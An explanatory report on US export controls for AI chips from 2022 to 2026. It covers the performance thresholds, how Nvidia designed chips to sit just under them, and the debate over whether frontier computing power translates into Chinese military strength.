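# US AI chip export controls and the link between frontier compute and military power

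## What the controls restrict and how they have changed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls. BIS issued the first controls three weeks after Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, set out the policy in a speech, and gave China's military modernization as the main reason. It tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. Policy has been less consistent since 2025. Within a few months, the government blocked sales of one chip, then allowed them and took a share of the revenue.

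The rules refer repeatedly to military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and civilian research and industry. Most of the chip controls depend on a chip's performance and destination, regardless of whether the buyer is a university, an internet company or a weapons manufacturer.

### Chips, licences and foreign factories

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs) rather than ordinary processors because GPUs carry out many multiplications at once. A single GPU is far too slow and has too little memory to hold the model, so developers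 spread the work over thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange results.

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the computing needs of large models double every 6 to 10 months, while the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubles about every 17 months. Developers cover much of the gap by buying more chips. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips, and the bottleneck there is often how fast each chip can read its memory. "Frontier compute" means these advanced chips in the large numbers that frontier models need. Three properties of a chip therefore matter: how fast it calculates, exchanges data with other chips, and reads its memory. US rules have limited each of these at one time or another.

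An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The Export Administration Regulations list which items need a licence and for which destinations. BIS also publishes how it will judge applications. It may apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve, or review case by case, weighing each application on its merits. The Entity List separately names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, even with goods that would not otherwise need one.

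Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make them. BIS reaches those factories through the foreign direct product rule, which puts an item made abroad under US jurisdiction if it meets two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the item is going to a destination, user or use that the rule names. A Taiwanese or Dutch company then needs a US licence, just as a Californian one would. American software and tools are so common in advanced chipmaking that the rule covers almost the whole industry.

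### October 2022: speed and interconnect

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released on 7 October 2022 created a new entry on the US control list, numbered 3A090, for high-performance chips. A chip fell under it only if it met two conditions together:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out its working memory.
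- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 4,800 either way. Some chips can skip zeros in their data, which raises their advertised speed, but the rule counts only the "dense" speed, measured without skipping.

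From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send such a chip, or a computer containing one, to China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications.

BIS also added an end-use control on supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Anyone who knew that a chip would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even for many chips well below the 3A090 limits. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

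The rest of the rule targeted China's capacity to make its own advanced chips. From 7 October, BIS controlled certain deposition tools, which lay thin films on silicon wafers. It also required a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. "Advanced" meant logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, and memory chips beyond set limits. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to service foreign-made equipment in those factories. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case, instead of with a presumption of denial, for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or close partner countries.

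### October 2023: arithmetic alone

The 2022 test restricted a chip only if it met both a speed threshold and a threshold for links to other chips, so a chip of any speed was exempt if those links ran slower than 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered two such chips in China, the A800 and the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the restricted A100 and H100, except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic.

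The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the interconnect condition and put two measures of arithmetic in its place. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the 2022 product:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The result is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

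Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. A limit on density catches small, efficient chips that are each under a TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

| Control entry | A data-centre chip falls under it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
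| 3A090.b | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more, and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Data-centre chips under 3A090.a need a licence. For the weaker chips under 3A090.b, an exporter to China can instead notify BIS in advance and wait 25 days to see whether it objects. Gaming chips and others not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above that exporters can use the notification route for them too.

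The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for chips, which in 2022 had covered China (and later Macau), to every country in three groups on the US lists, except those that also count as close partners. One of these groups, D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS presumes it will deny licences for D:5 countries and Macau and approve them for most others. The presumption of approval does not apply to companies with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm could no longer get around the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in the Gulf, for example.

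### Four chips under the two tests

Nvidia designed its chips close to the limits, as the table shows. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for dense 16-bit arithmetic and widely circulated figures for the H20. The silicon area is 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H20 and H200.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
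|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | Free to export | Free to export |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The A100's processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly over the 4,800 threshold, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions of the 2022 rule. The A800 calculates just as fast, but Nvidia cut its links to 400 GB/s, which took it out of the 2022 control. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed condition, so the A800's TPP of 4,992 put it under 3A090.a. Its density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 would also have been enough on its own.

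Nvidia built the H20 to fit the new limits. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 short of the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins for chips of moderate density. Above a TPP of 1,600, a chip is also controlled if its density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, reaches 3.2. The H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, but the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have reached the threshold. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it faster links than the A100 and about twice the memory bandwidth, neither of which the 2023 test measured. As a result, the H20 is weak for training models but fairly good for running them.

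Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how far the limits held exports back by comparing Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, the B300, with the fastest chip each rule would allow. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the fastest chip allowed under the 2022 test, since the H800 kept the H100's arithmetic performance. Under the limits that BIS introduced in 2023, the ratio is 23.6. The comparison assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside them sells an equivalent chip. It also covers only single chips, and a buyer can make up part of the difference by linking more of them together.

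### December 2024: memory and more machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made HBM a controlled product in its own right, with compliance due by 31 December 2024. It restricts memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, that generally seems to allow the old HBM2 standard and restrict HBM2e and everything newer. The rule affects Chinese companies that design their own AI processors and need memory for them. It does not cover HBM packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its memory attached.

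The same rule controlled more kinds of chipmaking equipment and software and created new foreign direct product rules for them. These cover machines built abroad that contain a chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. In a companion rule, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, mainly Chinese chip factories, toolmakers and related companies. For some of these organisations, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over certain equipment made abroad. However, the new equipment rules exempt exports from a list of partner countries, notably Japan and the Netherlands.

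### Reversals and remote access, 2025 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the weights (the numerical values learned in training) of certain closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

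US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip reversed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved customers, for a 25 percent fee.

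A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January 2026, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is well within both limits and has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The change applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau. An American laboratory must test the chips first, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

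BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, against 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The figures come from records covering December 2025 through May 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, though some recipients joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so the totals do not show how many chips were delivered.

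None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits such rentals. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a measure on "super intelligence" (SI), the term US government documents from late 2026 use for what others call AI.

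Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 760 H200s, or 5,070 H20s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

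## The case that frontier compute is military power

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan announced a new aim for US export controls in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security. Until then, the government had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

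The two aims lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, the government raises the export limit as American products improve, so rivals stay about the same distance behind. To get the largest possible lead, it keeps the limit fixed, and the gap grows every year as American products improve. BIS did this when it kept its threshold at 4,800 from October 2022 to October 2023, although Nvidia's leading chip was by then the H100, about three times as fast as the A100.

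Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that export controls can weaken an army. He said the United States and its allies had restricted technology exports there so severely in 2022 that Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that thorough and lasting controls on adversaries can over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". But Russia was short of ordinary chips, the kind that go inside missiles and vehicles. The processors that BIS restricted three weeks after he spoke sit in data centres, and their military value depends on what people compute with them.

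Sullivan's speech contains very little about AI. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears three times in the White House's published text: in the name of a commission, in a list of computing technologies, and in the name of a proposed computing resource for American researchers. Sullivan said that advances in computing were driving military modernization, but described no military use of an AI model. He ranked biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing, and did not name China in the passage on export controls.

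### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a fuller argument in the October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers for military purposes in two ways:

- Data analysis, including with AI, makes military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also improves autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognise and counter an enemy's signals.
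- Large calculations help engineers design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced weapons. They also help planners analyse battlefield effects.

BIS gave the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a further reason.

AI data analysis and weapons calculations need different levels of numerical precision. Simulating a nuclear explosion generally takes 64-bit numbers, while developers train frontier models mostly at 16 bits or fewer. The A100 passes the 4,800 threshold because of its 16-bit speed. At 64 bits it performs at most about 19.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of only 1,248 (19.5 × 64). The chip threshold therefore mainly catches AI processors, and BIS dealt with simulation more directly with a separate control on supercomputers.

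The cases that BIS cited, however, are mostly about supercomputers. They concern Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List:

- BIS had listed four in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China used for work on nuclear explosives.
- It had listed five in 2019 over exascale computing (a billion billion operations per second) and ties to the military.
- It had listed seven in April 2021 for supporting China's military actors, its military modernization or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

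The rule also covered the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, but BIS had listed those two in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang. On military AI, BIS stated in the rule that China was using the technology but gave no example.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it could not simply ban sales to the military. Its existing limits on what Americans could do for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to those who knew that their work contributed to a prohibited use. BIS argued that military-civil fusion weakens these limits by making that hard to know. It also said that chips designed by Chinese companies had been diverted to the military, but did not name any. In the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described the narrow goal of keeping technologies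 with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The controls cover every buyer in China, and only the argument about military-civil fusion connects them to that goal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made AI models an explicit part of its case for the controls in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It wrote that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS was now treating the chips as important because of the models they could produce. Its claims were also more about the future than those it made in 2022, when it described what China was already doing. In 2023 it described what models "can" do and what China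 "seeks".

When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it added that advanced AI could support powerful offensive cyber operations and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. A companion rule in 2023 had already mentioned cyberweapons. The worry about non-experts is about what anyone might do with a capable model, whichever country trained it. It has little to do with the PLA, since China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has its own experts.

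BIS also tied the memory control to a test in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind all these rules. The act makes it US policy to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and harm US national security. Under the same provision, the government is to use controls only as far as necessary, and only after fully considering the effect on the American economy.

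Because of the word "potential", BIS does not have to show that a chip is in a weapon or that the PLA has bought one. It does have to judge that the contribution would be significant, though it wrote that high-bandwidth memory "can" make such a contribution, which is looser than the act's "would". Another part of the act, as BIS summarises it, is easier to satisfy because it covers items that could be used in military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies.

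### The military reason in 2026

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad still gives the military reason for controls in its preamble. The preamble, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The Bureau's press release refers to national security but doesn't mention China or any military. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

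The chips now at issue stay in data centres outside China, so nobody can physically hand them to the PLA, and the danger lies entirely in the models and results that Chinese companies get from them. BIS also now exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because it considers that this civilian use does not pose the same threat. In 2022 BIS had argued that exporters could not reliably tell what a chip in China was for. For rented chips, it now expects data centres to know their customers and, for this exemption, what those customers are computing.

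The government has also approved large sales of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. Even if all of them were as slow as an H20, they would total about 355 million TPP, about 30 times the amount of rented computing power that now requires a licence. The two rules do not formally conflict, because BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, but officials evidently do not treat every large cluster owned by a Chinese company as an unacceptable military risk.

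### The argument in four premises

Taken together, the speech and the rules make an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced chips, in large numbers, make frontier models possible.
2. Frontier models add to a country's military strength.
3. Under military-civil fusion, chips sold to civilians can benefit the PLA, so a ban on military buyers alone would fail.
4. Denying China the chips can preserve an American lead.

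The conclusion needs all four. For example, if frontier models add little to military strength, the number of chips Chinese companies have does not matter for this purpose. The table shows what each text contributes.

| Text | 1. Chips make models possible | 2. Models add military strength | 3. Civilian chips benefit the PLA | 4. Denial preserves a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Not discussed | Stated for computing in general | Not discussed | Supported with the example of Russia |
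| BIS, October 2022 | Stated for AI in general | Stated for AI; cases given for supercomputers | Argued: end uses are hard to identify | Assumed |
| BIS, October 2023 | Stated | Stated | Carried over from 2022 | Cites the law on US technological leadership |
| BIS, December 2024 | Stated for memory | Stated, with cyber operations added | Supported with Chinese policy and state media | Assumed, though BIS describes China's efforts to build substitutes |
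| BIS, November 2026 | Stated, with a threshold for computing power | Stated, with a longer list of uses | Built into the rule, which goes by a company's headquarters | Stated: limits will undermine Chinese training |

BIS argues most extensively for the third premise. In the 2024 rule, it quotes Chinese state media calling chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion and notes the Communist Party's goal of a world-class military by 2049. These statements are good evidence of what the party wants, but weaker evidence that any particular company's chips or models reach the PLA.

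BIS supports the second premise mostly by listing uses. In the 2022 and 2024 rules, it does not estimate how much better a weapon, a cyber operation or a command system would be with a frontier model than with a smaller one that needs far fewer chips.

BIS itself raised a difficulty for the fourth premise in 2024, when it wrote that China was responding to the controls by funding its own makers of chipmaking tools and building alternative factories. BIS saw this as a reason to restrict more tools, but a critic could argue that it suggests the controls speed up China's development of substitutes.

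The argument for the controls extends beyond military uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" fits that description at least as well as it fits Estevez's aim of keeping technology from the security services.

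### Allen, Amodei and other supporters

Gregory Allen worked on AI policy at the Pentagon before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. His *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), published days after the October 2022 rule, explains how the controls are meant to stop China from replacing the AI chips it can no longer buy. China could try to make its own, but its chip designers depend on American software and its factories depend on American machines. Chinese toolmakers could try to build those machines, but they depend on American components. The United States restricted the chips, software, machines and components at the same time, so that each control blocks a way around another.

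This is a much better argument for the fourth premise than the Russian example, because it addresses the chips in question and China's most likely responses. It depends on other countries cooperating, because Japanese and Dutch companies also make machines that China needs, and a gap in any of the controls weakens the rest.

Allen also states the third premise bluntly. He argues that if China's policy is to erase the line between military and civilian buyers, the only realistic way to enforce a ban on military use is to stop selling chips to anyone in China.

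Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for the first premise in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released models close to the best American ones, and had reported that the final training run for one of them cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or that chips mattered less than the US government thought.

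Amodei's reply starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on computing. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He estimates that better methods cut the cost of reaching each level roughly fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on more capable models, which are worth more. So a country with ten times as many chips can apply the same improved methods to all of them and stay ahead.

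On this view, DeepSeek's low cost was roughly in line with the trend. Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. He put this within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

Amodei wrote that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027, a period with one year left. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might then take the lead by directing more talent and money to military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with this AI, at least for a while. Even a temporary lead might last, because AI systems can help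 build better ones. He thought smugglers could hide a chip trade worth $1 billion, but probably not one worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

Amodei says very little about how anyone would use this AI in war. His second premise relies on the AI being general, since a system better than nearly everyone at nearly everything would also be better at designing weapons, breaking into networks and planning campaigns. This makes his case stronger than a list of military uses if such systems arrive when he expects, but considerably weaker if progress is slower or armies take many years to adopt them.

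Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls. It competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to sell frontier models, and it buys AI chips in very large numbers. Controls that leave its Chinese rivals with fewer chips help its business, whether or not they improve national security.

Some supporters now leave out the military steps of the argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called China America's "foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect the American lead in "the AI race", but he did not mention a weapon, a military operation or the PLA. He treats the lead in AI as the security interest itself, which makes the case simpler but leaves the second premise unsupported.

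Sullivan later defended the controls mainly by saying they were designed to limit the fallout. In an interview after he left office, published as ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he said his team had considered the risk of Chinese retaliation before imposing them. It chose a "small yard, high fence" approach, with strict limits on a few of the most advanced technologies and most other trade left alone. He contrasted this with President Trump's 145 percent tariffs in 2025, which in his view provoked a massive reaction and forced the United States to back down.

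The "small yard" approach is consistent with seeking the largest possible lead only if the controls cover few technologies, and BIS has added memory, more chipmaking machines and rented computing since 2022. China also dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in products from cars to missiles, and could cut it off in response to controls. Sullivan acknowledged that the Biden administration had known about this weakness and had not fixed it, and said it had not moved quickly enough.

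## The case that the military link is weak or the controls misdirected

Critics of the controls disagree about the military argument. Some, including Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argue that China's armed forces have little need for American AI chips. Others accept that AI will change warfare but think that restricting chips for a whole country costs too much or pushes China into making its own. Proof that the PLA relies on frontier models would therefore weaken Huang's argument, but not the argument that China will replace the chips anyway.

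### Older chips and small models

Most weapons do not contain the newest chips. After the October 2022 rule, analysts told the South China Morning Post that it would have little effect on Chinese arms production for the time being, because the PLA's chips lag behind civilian ones. One commenter on the rule told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China, and that if the PLA needs better ones for AI, China can probably develop them, though slowly and at significant cost.

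Putting AI on a weapon does not necessarily change this, because running a small model takes far less computation than training a large one. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single A100 running at its full 312 trillion operations per second would take about 640 years, so developers use thousands of chips in a data centre. The finished model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than one A100 can hold.

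A drone needs little computing power to recognise a vehicle. A compact object-detection model with about three million parameters performs roughly 9 billion operations per image. At 30 images per second, that is 0.27 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of an A100's speed. Engineers can train such a model on a few ordinary graphics cards and run it on a cheap chip that falls far below any export-control threshold.

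In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, extends the point beyond weapons. He argues that many applications in network security, facial recognition, logistics and robotics can use models much simpler than the best ones, and that China can train and run these models on its own chips. He thinks advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that China will pay the extra cost where military or strategic technology is at stake.

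The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that some Chinese weapons may not rely on the most advanced chips. It repeated its earlier examples of hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers, which leave out AI models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a better answer in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). He agrees that computer vision often needs no advanced chips, but says that combining data from many sensors, running large language models and helping commanders make decisions all require them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that the PLA expects future wars to depend on AI-driven systems, so its demand for advanced chips should grow.

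So the objection holds for most of the weapons China has now, and probably for many of the drones it will build. It is much weaker for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, where the computing can happen in a data centre far from the fighting. The case for the controls has to rest mainly on those uses, which are fewer than the ones BIS lists.

### How few chips a military needs

Even where a military needs advanced chips, it may need very few. One PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. If a military wanted 1,000, that would be about one in every 880 of the chips that BIS recently approved for Chinese companies. A few shell companies could smuggle in that many while the controls kept hundreds of thousands from civilian firms. The ban could then mostly harm Chinese industry without preventing the PLA from getting the chips it needs.

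Huang argued in an interview with CNN (2025) that China's military would avoid American chips because the United States could cut off the supply at any time: "They simply can't rely on it." He also said that China already had plenty of computing capacity, including supercomputers built by its own engineers, and did not need Nvidia to build up its military.

Nvidia stood to gain much if the government accepted this. Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Fortune, 2025). His interest was the opposite of Anthropic's. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive.

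His first claim does not fit the PLA's own documents. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that PLA units have requested American chips, including restricted ones. His reasoning also has a gap, because the United States can stop future shipments, but chips that have already arrived keep working, and a model trained on them needs nothing more from Nvidia. A military could sensibly keep American chips out of a radar it must repair for thirty years and still use them to train models.

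The better reply to the objection that the PLA needs few chips is that it also benefits from the chips civilian companies use. McFaul and Bresnick argue that it does so by adopting models those companies have trained, such as DeepSeek's. If the companies have fewer chips and produce worse models, the PLA gets worse models too. On this view, the controls should target civilian developers.

Supporters also doubt that a ban limited to military buyers could work. In an earlier sample of PLA contracts, CSET found seven Chinese companies chosen to supply American-designed AI chips, and none was on the Entity List or the US list of military end users.

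This answers the objection about numbers, but it makes the case depend on how much a somewhat weaker model would handicap a military. It also assumes that the PLA cannot download an equally good model published by a developer in another country.

### Adoption rather than invention

A different line of criticism accepts that AI will transform warfare and doubts that having the best model decides who benefits. Its main source is a paper on electricity, which predates the controls and takes no position on them. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, treat AI as a general-purpose technology: one that keeps improving, spreads to a wide range of uses, and pays off fully only when people change other technologies to suit it. They argue that such technologies affect military power in three ways:

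- They improve many military activities a little or a lot, instead of producing one decisive weapon.
- They raise the productivity of the whole economy, so that a country can make more arms.
- They take decades to have their largest effects, because organisations have to change and people have to learn new skills.

Electricity fits this pattern. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but manufacturing productivity did not benefit fully until the 1920s, after factories had replaced a central engine and its belts with a motor for each machine. The US Navy could also have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Predictions about electricity's military uses were wrong too. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who led much of the US Navy's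 electrification, asserted in 1904 that radio had no military use.

Ding and Dafoe then ask which militaries gain most, and compare Britain with Russia. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and trained people to send coded messages. The Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

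To check whether Russia was just bad at all new technology, Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which have few civilian uses. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, and its best boats matched foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

For AI, they expect a wide pool of engineers to matter more than star researchers or cutting-edge capabilities. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) develops the economic side of the theory, arguing that countries pull ahead more by spreading such technologies through their economies than by dominating the newest industries. If the theory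 is right, a lead of a year or two in frontier models would count for little by itself.

But supporters of broad controls can use the same theory. If military strength depends on civilian industry, holding back China's civilian AI sector weakens the PLA too. Adoption also takes chips, since every user of a model needs some computing power. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from CSIS, where Gregory Allen works, quotes a Tencent cloud executive who said in May 2025 that the shortage of chips was the most severe problem. He expected tighter controls to widen China's gap with the United States in AI adoption, at least in the short term.

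The timetable is the weakest part of the theory. Ding and Dafoe, who wrote before ChatGPT, acknowledge that it rests on one historical case and note some evidence that new technologies now pay off sooner. Electrifying a warship meant rebuilding it, whereas a headquarters can install a new model on computers it already has. But training officers to use the model well and deciding when to trust it may still take many years.

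### Economic containment

China's government rejects the military explanation. It filed a complaint about the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and obstructing normal trade. *U.S., as tech leader, should cooperate with the world*, an opinion column by Lamb for the state broadcaster CGTN, says the controls aim at technological hegemony and that the United States practises military-civil fusion too.

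Paul Triolo makes a more detailed version of this case in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. He is a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads technology policy work. Triolo argues that all militaries draw on civilian technology and that the vast majority of Chinese AI applications are civilian. China's plan aims to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Triolo concludes that the controls appear mostly, if not entirely, designed to slow China's economic development.

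He also says there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. But a model could help planners or hackers for years without deciding a war, and US export law sets a lower standard, a significant contribution to military potential.

BIS had already answered the charge of protectionism in 2023, when it responded to 43 public comments on the original rule. One commenter argued that American companies stay ahead of Chinese rivals by reinvesting their Chinese revenue in research, and another warned that China might retaliate. BIS wrote that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures" and described them as focused enough to avoid impairing civilian trade. That description is hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial for every buyer in China.

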